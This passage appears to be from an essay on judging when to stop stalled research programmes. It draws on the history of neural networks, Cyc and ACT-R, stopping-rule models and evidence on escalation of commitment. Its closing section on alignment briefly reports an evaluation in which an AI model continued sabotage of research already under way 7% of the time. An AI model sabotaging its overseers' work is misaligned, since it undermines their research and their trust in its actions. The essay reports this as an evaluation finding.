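The same signs would have condemned neural networks in 1970, but in 2000 the answer would have been unclear. A neural network consists of many simple connected units. It learns from examples, by strengthening some connections and weakening others, instead of following rules written by people. Almost all of today's leading AI systems work this way, but most AI researchers had given up on the idea by 1970, and it was out of fashion again by 2000. Because neural networks later succeeded, they are a good check on the signs drawn from Soar, ACT-R and Cyc, none of which has reached its goal.

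The table lists six signs, each with the projects that best illustrate it, and grades neural networks on each sign at three dates. The grades are rough, and another reader might put some of them one step higher or lower.

| Sign | About 1970 | About 2000 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts come true (Cyc) | Bad: bold promises, not kept | Few to check | Few to check |
| Success on tests set by others (Cyc) | Bad: failed some very simple ones | Good, on narrow tasks | Very good |
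| Use by outsiders (Soar, Cyc) | Bad: most groups had left | Good: banks read cheques with them | Good: phones recognised speech with them |
| Changes forced by evidence (Soar) | Unclear: known fault, no working repair | Good | Good |
| Comparison with a baseline (ACT-R, Cyc) | Bad | Mixed: level with newer methods | Very good |
| Openness (Cyc) | Good | Good | Good |

### The case against networks in 1970

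Frank Rosenblatt developed an early neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. According to *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 essay by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, a philosopher and his engineer brother, Rosenblatt described it as the first machine "capable of having original ideas". Perhaps a hundred groups later experimented with perceptrons. Their machines usually worked well on very simple problems and got much worse as the problems got harder.

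In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran a rival laboratory at MIT, explained part of the reason in their book *Perceptrons*. They proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections can't do certain simple tasks unless it is impractically large. One such task is telling whether a picture has an odd number of lit dots. With only two dots, the perceptron has to fire when exactly one is lit. It multiplies each input by the strength of its connection, adds up the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold, *t*. Call the two strengths *a* and *b*.

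1. With no dots lit the total is 0 and the unit must stay silent, so *t* is at least 0.
2. With one dot lit it must fire, so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*.
3. With both lit it must stay silent, so *a* + *b* can't be more than *t*.
4. But step 2 makes *a* + *b* greater than 2*t*, and 2*t* is at least as big as *t*. This contradicts step 3, so no strengths will work.

An extra layer solves the problem. One hidden unit fires if at least one dot is lit, another fires if both are, and the output unit fires if the first does and the second doesn't. But researchers in 1970 had no widely used method for training hidden units. That changed in 1986 with the spread of backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Minsky and Papert had guessed that adding layers would prove "sterile", though they called finding out an important research problem.

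Dreyfus and Dreyfus write that by 1970 neural network research had shrunk to "a few lonely, underfunded efforts" and that Rosenblatt's funding had run out. Networks also did badly against the obvious rival, symbolic programs, which apply rules to symbols. Those programs were proving theorems in logic, while perceptrons needed an immense amount of calculation to tell a horizontal line from a vertical one.

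The shortage of users and money wasn't independent evidence, though. *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines Minsky and Papert's proofs and how people interpreted them. It argues that the official reading, that researchers had to abandon networks, resulted from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own way of allocating resources. The official history changed after networks revived in the late 1980s. A funder who judged networks in 1970 by how few laboratories worked on them would partly have been measuring the effects of other funders' decisions.

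### From cheques to photographs

By 2000 networks had some solid achievements. One had learned to play backgammon at a very high standard by playing against itself. Another could steer a vehicle on real roads, mostly straight highways. The best evidence came from handwriting recognition. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues reported that their network LeNet-5 misread 0.95% of the digits in a public test set, or 0.8% when they added distorted copies of the training digits to its training data. By then, machines using similar networks were reading over 10% of the cheques in the United States.

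A newer method, the support vector machine, also had a 0.8% error rate on those digits, and it had a tidier mathematical theory. Many researchers preferred it. In 2000 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

The 2012 result was much harder to dismiss. In the ImageNet competition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and were marked correct if the right category was among their top five guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a group of neural networks that got 15.3% wrong. The next best team got 26.2% wrong, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner, so the other teams had made little or no progress. The organisers had set the test, the baselines were rival groups' best efforts, and Krizhevsky released his code.

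### Which signs gave false alarms?

Four of the six signs were bad in 1970. All four were accurate about the perceptrons of the time, but they were false alarms about the underlying idea that a machine can learn what it needs by adjusting its connections. A funder who turned down a request for a five-year grant would probably have missed little, because backpropagation took another 16 years to catch on. The baseline gave a second, milder false alarm around 2000.

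Missed forecasts were an especially poor guide because both sides had them. In 1965 Herbert Simon, Newell's long-time collaborator, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Rosenblatt's promises look no worse. Forecast slippage may still be useful for tracking one team over time, as it was with Cyc, but a funder in 1970 couldn't have used it to choose between the two programmes.

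Neural network research stayed open even in its lean years. Rosenblatt had published enough for his critics to prove theorems about his machines, and those theorems showed later researchers which designs to avoid. But Soar and ACT-R are open too, so openness can't be a sign that a programme will succeed. It mostly helps other people learn from the work if the programme fails.

The most useful sign was probably how the programme responded to its failure. Neural-network researchers kept their hard core and eventually fixed the problem the evidence had pointed to, the number of layers they could train. Although a reviewer in 1970 could not have foreseen that change, she could have seen that the failure was precise, since researchers knew how to train one layer but not two. Rosenbloom similarly knew how to build a rule but not when to build one. The decisive gap is easier to identify, though,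 when you know that somebody later filled it.

### An outsider's verdict on AI

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked Lighthill, an applied mathematician, for an independent view of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973), he used two of the signs in the table. He compared AI's results with researchers' forecasts and concluded that no part of the field had made the impact they had promised. He also compared AI with ordinary engineering, which in the same years had produced an automatic landing system that flew better than human pilots.

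Lighthill saw some promise in automating specific jobs and in computer models of the brain, but very little in the general-purpose robots that were supposed to connect the two. Some of his judgements lasted better than others. He reported that students of the field thought a general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge was unrealistic before 2000, and they were right. But he also wrote that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", about 25 years before LeNet-5.

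He was gentler about neural networks, which he classed with the study of the brain. He accepted that speculative work on networks for memory and classification had a place, as long as the modellers mastered the biological facts. He was kinder than most AI researchers at the time, but his view also shows how hard it was to guess where the method would matter. He expected practical automation to succeed by using increasingly detailed human knowledge of each problem, but networks later did well largely by learning from data.

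The report led to a severe loss of confidence in AI, both in British universities and at the Council itself, that lasted almost a decade. McCarthy noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the report's author claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland objected, in a reply printed in the same volume as the report, that the work on robots was basic research with its own aim of finding out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour. If he was right, the Council had judged basic research unfavourably because it wasn't useful to neighbouring fields.

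### A critic who was right once

Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, called symbolic AI a "paradigm case" of a degenerating research programme. He described such a programme as one that begins with impressive results in a limited area, then runs into important problems that its methods fail to solve, and loses its researchers once a progressive alternative appears. This definition is looser than Lakatos's because it doesn't mention new predictions, and neural networks would have met it in 1970.

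Dreyfus realised that critics could dismiss his verdict as a report on what was in fashion, so he also argued that Cyc itself would fail. He thought common sense was mostly a skill rather than a stock of facts. He argued that a symbolic system takes longer to find the relevant fact as it gains more facts, whereas people find relevant facts more easily as they learn more about a situation. Lenat had just given his project a 60% chance of success. Cyc got round much of the speed problem but never learned by reading, and Dreyfus's prediction about whether the project would succeed has held up better than Lenat's.

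Dreyfus was nearly as doubtful about neural networks. In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought they might be "getting a deserved chance to fail", and four years later Dreyfus thought they probably were. He argued that any set of examples can be generalised in countless ways, and that a network might need something like a human brain, or even human needs and a human body, to choose the ways people find sensible. He wrote that nobody had any idea how to make a network generalise as human-like intelligence would require. Networks trained on text and pictures have since learned to handle a wide range of new questions without a body. He was much too pessimistic about what they could do, though not entirely wrong, since they still make mistakes that no person would make.

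Both predictions came from the same philosophy. A funder who hired him in 1992 because he had been right about symbolic AI would have got bad advice about what to fund next.

### The Newell Test of 2003

Two of ACT-R's developers tried a more systematic approach in 2003. Their Newell Test grades a theory of the mind on 12 criteria adapted from Newell's lists, and they applied it to ACT-R and to connectionism, the name psychologists use for neural-network models of the mind. They thought it would be wrong to grade their own theory against somebody else's, so they ranked each theory's results only against its other results, giving each theory one "Best", four "Better", two "Mixed", four "Worse" and one "Worst". Connectionism's "Better" for language therefore means that language was one of its stronger points, not that it beat ACT-R.

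| Criterion | Connectionism in 2003 | ACT-R in 2003 | Neural networks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using vast knowledge | Worse | Mixed | A clear strength |
| Using language | Better | Worse | A clear strength |
| Combining knowledge, as in inference and analogy | Worse | Mixed | Strong, with odd lapses |
| Working at human speed | Worse | Best | Fast, but with no good account of human timing |

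The grade for vast knowledge was reasonable, because training a network on something new often overwrote what it had already learned. This can still happen, but developers largely avoid it by training on an enormous mixture of material at once. Language models can now answer questions on almost any subject, which has become one of the main reasons people use them.

For language, the graders suggested judging a theory by tests society already uses, such as reading a passage and answering questions about it. They called ACT-R's treatment of language "fragmentary" and said connectionist models were "hardly ready to take the SAT", the American university entrance exam. In 2023 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on the reading and writing part, so by the graders' own measure, neural networks had passed within twenty years.

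The test was about theories of the human mind, though, and a system can be very good at language without explaining how people do it. Language models are trained on far more words than any child hears. The low grade for timing is also still justified, because the time a network takes to produce an answer is a poor guide to how long a person would need.

Connectionists who commented on the test at the time thought it was unfair. One complained that the graders had chosen a "straw man" by considering only classical networks, which mostly pass signals forward and learn by methods such as backpropagation. He wanted them to assess networks with two-way connections and a mixture of learning rules. He cited an experiment in which babies hear made-up syllables in a pattern such as ABB and then notice when the pattern changes to ABA. Critics had said that noticing the change required rules. He reported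 that a network of his preferred type could also learn the difference after brief exposure, provided it had first been trained on syllables that were sometimes repeated. He therefore thought connectionism deserved a higher grade for combining knowledge.

His complaint about the choice of contestant was reasonable, but the later successes came mostly from backpropagation, the method he considered old-fashioned. The graders had picked roughly the right branch of the field but underrated it, and their critic expected more from another branch.

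Two other commentators, who worked on stacks of neural networks, conceded that their systems could not yet transfer what they had learned to new tasks or use language like an adult. They had designed a system that would answer a company's telephones with the language ability of a three-year-old. They blamed the shortcomings largely on the technology of the day. A sceptical funder would have discounted this explanation, since nearly every struggling team can give it, but it turned out to be largely true.

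The graders expected that connectionists who took the 12 criteria seriously would move towards symbols, and perhaps towards something like ACT-R, but most of the later gains came from larger networks and more data. Today's models do often solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning in words and equations. This fits rather well with the argument classical connectionists were already making in 2003 that apparent symbolic reasoning depends on external symbols such as words.

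### The programmes nobody remembers

This comparison includes neural networks because they succeeded and Soar, ACT-R and Cyc because they are famous, so the sample was not chosen fairly. Kotseruba and Tsotsos collected 195 cognitive architectures from 17 surveys, online catalogues and searches. The catalogues mentioned most of them only briefly.

Even their own survey, which aimed to be inclusive, couldn't cover them all. To qualify, an architecture normally needed a working implementation, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed papers. That left 84, of which 49 were still active. A project that ran out of money after two years would rarely have met those conditions, and it's the sort of project a funder most needs to know about. (They also left out deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, because in 2016 it did not amount to a unified framework. They did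 expect it to play some role in future architectures.)

An invented example shows why the missing projects matter. Suppose 200 research programmes stall and only four recover. Three of those four had failures as precise as the one Minsky and Papert found, but so did 49 of the 196 that never recovered. Of the 52 programmes with precise failures, then, three recovered (about 6%), compared with one of the other 148 (about 0.7%). The sign is useful, because recovery is more than eight times as likely among programmes that show it, but 94% of them still fail. Anyone who studied only the four recoveries would conclude that a precise failure is an excellent sign, because three of them had one.

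Nobody has measured how often these signs give false alarms. To do that, someone would have to list the programmes that looked stalled at a particular date, including the obscure ones, grade them using only documents from that time, and then find out what became of them. The history of neural networks can show only that a sign sometimes gives a false alarm.

### Did networks simply have to wait for computers?

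A defender of the 1970 sceptics could say that no sign within the programme would have helped, because networks succeeded when computing power became cheap and data became plentiful. There is good evidence for this. LeNet-5 had about 60,000 adjustable values, while the network Krizhevsky's team built in 2012 had about 60 million. The team trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs for five or six days, using two graphics cards made for video games. The design had some important new features, but its main ideas were more than twenty years old.

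Dreyfus and Dreyfus also report that with the computers of the 1960s, network researchers seemed able to do only speculative neuroscience and psychology. Special hardware might not have helped much. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that making neural networks work twenty years earlier would have taken a probably unaffordable amount of silicon. This is only a comment, but it plausibly explains why more determination alone would not have been enough.

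Still, a reviewer can ask whether a method improves when it gets more of the resource it needs. Some barely improve. Lighthill pointed out that in automatic theorem proving, the number of possibilities grew so fast that it cancelled out the benefit of faster computers. If a program has ten options at each step, looking three steps further multiplies the possibilities by 1,000, so a computer a thousand times faster adds only three steps.

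There was better evidence for neural networks on this point by 1998. LeCun's team trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits, found that it made fewer mistakes with each increase, and concluded that more data would help further. Computing power was getting cheaper every year whether or not anyone worked on networks, and the web was filling up with text and photographs. A reviewer could have put those facts together in 2000 but not in 1970, because the experiments then showed perceptrons failing as tasks grew, and nobody had yet trained a deep network on enough data to see a trend.

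Cyc would have failed this check, since it didn't start learning by reading even after it had the facts Lenat was waiting for. But theoretical arguments about growth can mislead in either direction. Chess programs face the same explosion of possibilities as theorem provers, and Lighthill found that they played no better than good amateurs. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, largely by searching about 200 million positions a second, because looking a few moves further ahead turned out to improve play a great deal.

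## When should a programme be stopped, and do people stop then?

After grading a programme on all these signs, a reviewer still has to decide how poor a record justifies ending it. Feyerabend asked why one shouldn't wait a little longer. One answer is that each extra year costs money and, after a long run without success, is less likely to bring success than the year before. A simple model can quantify this, but its inputs are guesses, so it is probably most useful for showing which disagreements matter.

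### A model with one prize

Suppose there is a probability *p* that a programme's methods can reach its goal. If they can, the team succeeds at a rate of *r* a year, so *r* = 0.1 means roughly a one-in-ten chance each year, however long the team has been working. If they can't, the team never succeeds. The work costs *c* a year, and success is worth *V*.

1. A feasible programme has a probability of e^(−rt) of still being without success after *t* years.
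2. An infeasible programme is certain to be without success.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a programme with no success after *t* years is feasible is therefore p·e^(−rt) ÷ (p·e^(−rt) + 1 − p). Call this the funder's belief.
4. Over the next short stretch of work, the expected gain per year is belief × *r* × *V* and the cost per year is *c*. The funder should continue while belief × *r* × *V* is greater than *c*.

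Until the team has a success, the funder's confidence in the programme can only fall. Once the next month isn't worth paying for, no later month will be either, so the funder only needs to look one month ahead.

If *p* = 0.5, *r* = 0.1, the prize is $200 million and the cost is $5 million a year, then 50 out of 100 such programmes can't work. Of the 50 that can, about 18 will still have had no success after ten years. That leaves 68 unsuccessful programmes, 18 of them feasible, so belief has fallen to 0.27. The threshold is 5 ÷ (0.1 × 200) = 0.25, which belief reaches after about 11 years. For a team in its eighth year, belief would be 0.31, and if the team asked for five more years, the funder should offer three.

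By year 11, about 33 of the 100 programmes have succeeded. The funder closes the other 67, about 17 of which would have worked eventually. So even a funder who follows the best possible rule closes about a third of the feasible programmes, and finding one of them later does not show that the funder made a mistake.

| Stop after | Chance of success by then | Expected gain minus cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
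| 5 years | 20% | 17.0 |
| 8 years | 28% | 21.3 |
| 11 years | 33% | 22.5 |
| 14 years | 38% | 21.5 |
| 20 years | 43% | 14.8 |
| 30 years | 48% | −3.7 |

The exact stopping date hardly matters, because stopping three years early or late costs about $1 million out of $22.5 million. Carrying on for thirty years, however, turns a good investment into a loss.

The starting guesses matter much more. A reviewer who begins with *p* = 0.3 should stop after 2.5 years, while one who begins with 0.7 but agrees about everything else should continue for 19.5. A reviewer who thinks the prize is worth ten times as much should continue for 37 years. Two honest people can therefore read the same decade of failure correctly and still disagree about whether to continue.

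(The model leaves out a good deal. A dollar in year 20 counts the same as a dollar today, and a stopped programme can't restart. The cost *c* should also reflect what the money could have achieved elsewhere, which may be more than the salaries it pays.)

### When a lack of success is weak evidence

Suppose the work is slower, with *r* = 0.03. After ten years without success, a reviewer's belief that the programme works should fall only from 0.5 to 0.43, because a slow programme that works would probably also go ten years without success.

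Slow programmes also have a smaller chance of success in any given year, so they need a larger prize to be worth starting. With a $200 million prize, this one would not have been worth starting, because its expected return would have been only 0.5 × 0.03 × $200 million, or $3 million a year. The prize would have to be above $333 million to justify starting. At $667 million, the stopping threshold would again be 0.25, and belief would take about 37 years to reach it. A funder who relied on the final result alone would pay for all of that time, about as long as Soar or Cyc has lasted.

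Struggling teams often explain that the work is feasible but slower than they expected. Suppose the funder initially believes there is a 50% chance that a programme is infeasible, a 25% chance that it is feasible at the faster rate and a 25% chance that it is feasible at the slower one. With the original prize and cost, the programme is worth starting, but the funder should stop it after about five years. At that point there is still a 42% chance that it is feasible, but most of that probability is on the slower rate, at which the programme isn't worth $5 million a year. The funder could therefore be right to stop paying even if the team is right that its method will work.

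Intermediate evidence can show much sooner whether a programme is feasible. Suppose feasible programmes have an 80% chance of passing some milestone by year five, and infeasible ones have a 20% chance. Missing the milestone divides the odds of feasibility by four, so a probability of 0.5 falls to 0.2. Passing it raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8. At the slow rate, it would take 46 years without success to lower the odds as much as missing the milestone does.

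The milestone must be one that an infeasible programme would probably miss. Cyc's staff could have added a million assertions even if the system could never learn to read, so reaching that count was only weak evidence that the programme was feasible.

### Working against a deadline

Some results are useful only if they arrive in time, such as a safety method for an AI system that developers will build in three years. A feasible programme that takes ten years on average has a 26% chance of finishing within three years (1 − e^(−0.3)) if it needs a single breakthrough, which could come at any moment. If it needs two breakthroughs in sequence, each taking five years on average, the chance is 12%. If it needs five in sequence, each taking two years on average, the chance is 2%.

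All three programmes would truthfully report an average of ten years, so a funder with a deadline needs to ask how many steps still have to succeed one after another. This matters much less when there is plenty of time. The answer also changes as the work goes on. If the two-step team has already made its first breakthrough, it has a 45% chance of finishing within three years.

A deadline can also make it right to stop before the deadline arrives. Suppose the two-step team has not finished its first step, which only a feasible programme can finish, and the funder's belief that the programme is feasible is 0.5. The prize is still $200 million and the cost is still $5 million a year. Once fewer than about 20 months remain, the first step is no longer worth funding, because too little time would be left for the second. The programme may be as promising as ever in the long run, and a funder without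 the deadline could sensibly take it over.

### Why a field may want some people to stay

The model so far describes each programme in isolation. But a field usually has several approaches to the same problem, and not everybody needs to work on the best one.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). In an invented example of the kind he had in mind, six researchers can each work on method A or method B. With *n* people working on it, A succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) and B with probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), so each extra person adds less to a method's chance of success than the one before.

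| People on A | People on B | Chance that at least one method works |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 59% |
| 5 | 1 | 64% |
| 4 | 2 | 66% |
| 3 | 3 | 65% |

All six could agree that A is more likely to succeed, but if they all worked on A, the field would lose seven percentage points. The field does best when two of them work on the other method, even though they think it is half as likely to succeed as A.

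Kitcher suggested that less noble motives could help. If all six work on A and share the credit equally, each has about a 10% chance of being the one who solves the problem. Somebody who moves to B alone has a 15% chance of solving it (or about 11% of solving it first, since both methods might work). One ambitious person would therefore move to B, although in this example the second wouldn't. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defended the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. Society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, and he argued that the custom leads scientists to divide themselves between approaches in roughly the way society would want.

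Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) describes how scientists can abandon the better of two methods too early. His example is stomach ulcers. Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria caused them, but a 1954 study of more than a thousand patients failed to find any, and interest faded until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found the bacteria in the early 1980s. Later writers have questioned how much the 1954 study contributed to that loss of interest. In Zollman's simulations, each scientist tests whichever of two methods currently looks better and shares the results with colleagues. An unlucky run of results can persuade everybody to drop the better method, and since nobody then tests it, nobody discovers the mistake.

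Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results made this mistake more often than groups whose members saw fewer of them. Stubborn scientists also helped, because they kept testing the unpopular method. But groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected did badly, because their members took too long to agree. In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran this kind of model and found that limiting communication helped only in a narrow range of cases, mainly when the two methods were hard to tell apart.

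A funder should therefore be slower to stop the last team working on an approach than one of ten. This argument supports keeping one or two teams, but only while they still produce evidence that others would notice. It doesn't justify keeping a whole field on a method that most of its members doubt.

### Do people throw good money after bad?

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw published the best-known experiment on stopping. Business students played an executive at a company with two divisions. Some chose which division would get $10 million of research money, and others learned that somebody else had already chosen. All of them then read how both divisions had done over the five years after that choice, and split another $20 million between the two.

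*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had chosen a division to fund later gave it 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) if it had done badly, but only 46.0% (about $9.2 million) if it had done well. The effect was weaker when somebody else had made the first choice. Staw concluded that people put more into a failing course of action when they are responsible for it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment.

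Staw's result has not held up very well. Armstrong and his co-authors used Staw's case materials but changed the subject from research to advertising or product design. Across seven comparisons with 365 students, those who got bad news reinvested 54% on average and those who got good news reinvested 55%. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, kept the original research setting. Their participants, also 365 in number, gave more to the division that was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which had a preregistered analysis plan, found partial support for Staw.

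The students' behaviour was also not clearly a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that the students had too little information to work out which division would give the better return, so either choice was defensible. The students were not given the stopping model's *p* or *r*, and research spending often takes more than five years to pay off.

A better test needs a task with a right answer. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) reports three experiments based on poker, in which players either spent points to reveal the next card or quit and kept their remaining points, which were worth real money. The computer could calculate the chance of losing at every stage. In the first experiment, 51 people each played 100 rounds, and the computer made the early bets for them in half of those rounds. Players were more likely to continue when they had made the early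 bets themselves.

The later experiments also measured the opposite mistake, quitting too early. People who were responsible for the earlier bets tended to stay in too long, while people who had inherited them tended to quit hands that were worth playing. Giving the decision to a newcomer to prevent escalation may therefore introduce a bias towards quitting. These results may not carry over to research programmes, however, because a poker hand lasts only a minute or so and nobody's career depends on it.

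People's past mistakes also affect their later decisions. In two experiments with managers responsible for innovation, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) found that persisting with a failing project and abandoning a promising one had different effects on how the managers handled a later project. A funder's patience may therefore depend partly on which of these mistakes it made last.

### Companies with only one drug

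The stakes are much higher when drug companies decide whether to stop a project. A new drug goes through three phases of human trials, each usually larger and more expensive than the last, and after each phase the company must decide whether to continue. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared established companies with "early-stage" ones, which typically had nothing on the market and only one or two drugs in development.

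| | Early-stage companies | Established companies |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs moved from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 61.4% (59 of 96) | 45.3% (63 of 139) |
| Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 6% | 12% |
| Of those Phase II drugs, moved to Phase III within three years | 13.6% (8 of 59) | 34.9% (22 of 63) |
| Of those Phase II drugs, eventually approved | 8.5% | 28.6% |

The early-stage companies pushed more drugs forward, and those drugs did worse. Guedj and Scharfstein explain this by the private benefit that managers get from keeping a project alive, such as a job that depends on it. They note that the benefit could equally stand for over-optimism. A manager at a large company can drop one drug and work on another, but a manager with a single drug may have to close the firm if they drop it. Cycorp, which had only Cyc, was in a similar position.

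The stopping model can also include a private benefit to the people who decide. If carrying on is worth $2 million a year to them personally, they will continue until belief falls to 0.15 instead of 0.25. In the first example, they would stop after 17 years instead of 11. This can happen even if they are honest and don't realise that the benefit is influencing them.

The problem was worse at early-stage companies with plenty of cash. They moved 75.6% of their drugs into Phase II, and only one of the resulting 31 Phase II drugs went on to Phase III within three years. Early-stage companies with little cash behaved more like the established companies, presumably because they had to persuade outside investors to pay for the next trial. Most of the early-stage companies' drugs had a larger company involved, but this was a weak check, as those drugs moved forward at much the same rate as the others.

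There are other possible explanations. Small companies might reasonably pursue drugs that were less likely to succeed if those drugs would be worth more when they did. But the two groups' drugs were about equally novel, and the few that early-stage companies launched sold less, averaging $12.7 million in their first year compared with $99.7 million for the other group's. Small companies might also be worse at running trials, which could explain some of the poor results even if they were not reluctant to stop. The classification is also rough, since it counts a company as early-stage if its revenue was below $30 million.

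This is probably the best evidence that people stop too late when their organisation depends on one project. It can't show that the established companies stopped at the right time, because if they dropped a good drug after Phase I, there would be no Phase II results to reveal the mistake.

### An agency whose staff can end projects

Most public funders choose a project, pay for it and wait. Agencies modelled on DARPA, the American military research agency, manage projects more closely. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes programme managers who come from universities or industry for three to five years, choose projects themselves and manage them against technical milestones. Under Tony Tether, who took over DARPA in 2001, the agency made more use of go/no-go milestones, under which a project ended if its team missed one.

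At ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA, programme directors have a duty as well as a right to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017).

The agency's staff do seem to use their powers to abandon a project, or to shrink or extend its budget or timeline. Goldstein and Kearney (2020) analysed the agency's internal data in *Know when to fold 'em* and found that staff changed projects frequently, most often by adjusting the timeline. Staff reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good performance, which is the reverse of what Staw's students did.

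Projects that staff had cut or shortened were also less likely to produce research outputs in the short term than other projects that ended up the same size. Staff may have correctly picked out the weak projects, or the cuts may have disrupted teams that were doing well enough. Short-term outputs are also an awkward measure for an agency that exists to fund projects that are unlikely to succeed, because a project cut in its second year might have succeeded in its tenth. The data do show that a public funder can respond to bad news, which many people doubt.

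The short terms of employment may help, because the person who judges a project is often not the person who chose it. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested separating those two decisions in a working organisation and found support for it under some conditions. The poker experiments suggest that the new person may also be too quick to quit, so it would be useful to know how many of the projects ARPA-E dropped later succeeded with other money.

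### Grants that tolerate failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The third was a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. The reviewers liked the other two, but thought this one was almost certain to fail and advised him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it. Four years later it was working, and the reviewers of his next application told him they were glad he had ignored the advice. In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

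Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) begin *Incentives and Creativity* with this story, but concede that it might be untypical. For evidence, they compare two ways of funding biologists. A standard NIH grant typically lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project and was hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, appointed scientists for about five years, let them change direction, and usually renewed them at least once. Its first review was lenient, and scientists it dropped got two more years of funding while they looked for another source.

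The researchers compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who had most resembled the HHMI group before the appointments. They estimated that the HHMI programme led its scientists to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

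These results suggest that funders stop programmes too early. If they are right, ordinary grants with short reviews discourage researchers from starting work that would look bad at the first review, so some programmes never start. The stopping model leaves this out because it treats *r* as a fact about the programme. Gustavo Manso, one of the three researchers, had argued in earlier theoretical work that a funder may do better by promising not to stop a scientist after a poor start, because a scientist who trusts that promise can try something harder. This can be true even when stopping would be sensible once the poor start has happened.

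This evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because HHMI picked its scientists for their promise and the comparison can adjust only for measured differences. The appointments also came with prestige and generous budgets, either of which could have attracted citations. The blog Nintil raised the questions of whether so large an effect was too good to be true and whether the approach would work outside a small elite. HHMI's second review depended much more on performance than its first, so the study supports a long first period followed by a serious judgement.

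This is compatible with the drug company evidence because the two groups had different incentives. The drug managers decided whether to continue projects that their own jobs depended on, and they tended to go on too long. The NIH reviewers had nothing to lose by ending somebody else's project, and they saw it only at short intervals. A multi-year programme may well face both pressures at once, with insiders whose jobs depend on continuing and outsiders whose view is too short-term to justify it.

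### What happens when a leader dies

Whole fields may also stick with a direction too long. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared each scientist's research areas with similar areas whose leading figure had survived.

After a star died, the star's former collaborators published less in the area. People who had never worked with the star published over 8% more on average, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited and tended to draw on different earlier research. These newcomers had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star, even though few of the stars had directly controlled grants or journals. Where the star's close colleagues still had such control, fewer outsiders entered the area.

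That is evidence of entrenchment, because it shows that a strong leader can keep good rival ideas out of a field. It doesn't show that the leader's own programme had stagnated, since a productive programme might deter outsiders just as effectively. The new papers may also have been highly cited partly because a field without its leader was looking for a new direction. A funder still has reason to check who isn't applying. If the only people proposing work in an area are the founder's former students and co-authors, alternatives may seem to be lacking because the programme is dominant. The funder can test that by offering money for a rival approach while the founder is still there to argue against it.

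## Can progress in alignment research be measured?

It is hard to find milestones in alignment that an unworkable programme would probably miss, partly because the systems researchers most want to make safe do not exist yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger wrote that most language models of the time seemed pretty well aligned but that he was still very worried about future ones. For anyone who shares his view, good behaviour in current models is only indirect evidence about the systems that matter most.

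Success would also partly mean that harm doesn't happen, and a run of harmless tests is only limited evidence of that. If a model does something harmful with probability *p* on each test, the probability that it gets through *n* independent tests without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. After 1,000 harmless tests, a true rate of 0.3% is therefore still just about plausible, and a model with that rate would do harm about 3,000 times in a million uses.

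The results also depend on what researchers look for. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no case in which the models it tested sabotaged research unprompted. But when it tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did.

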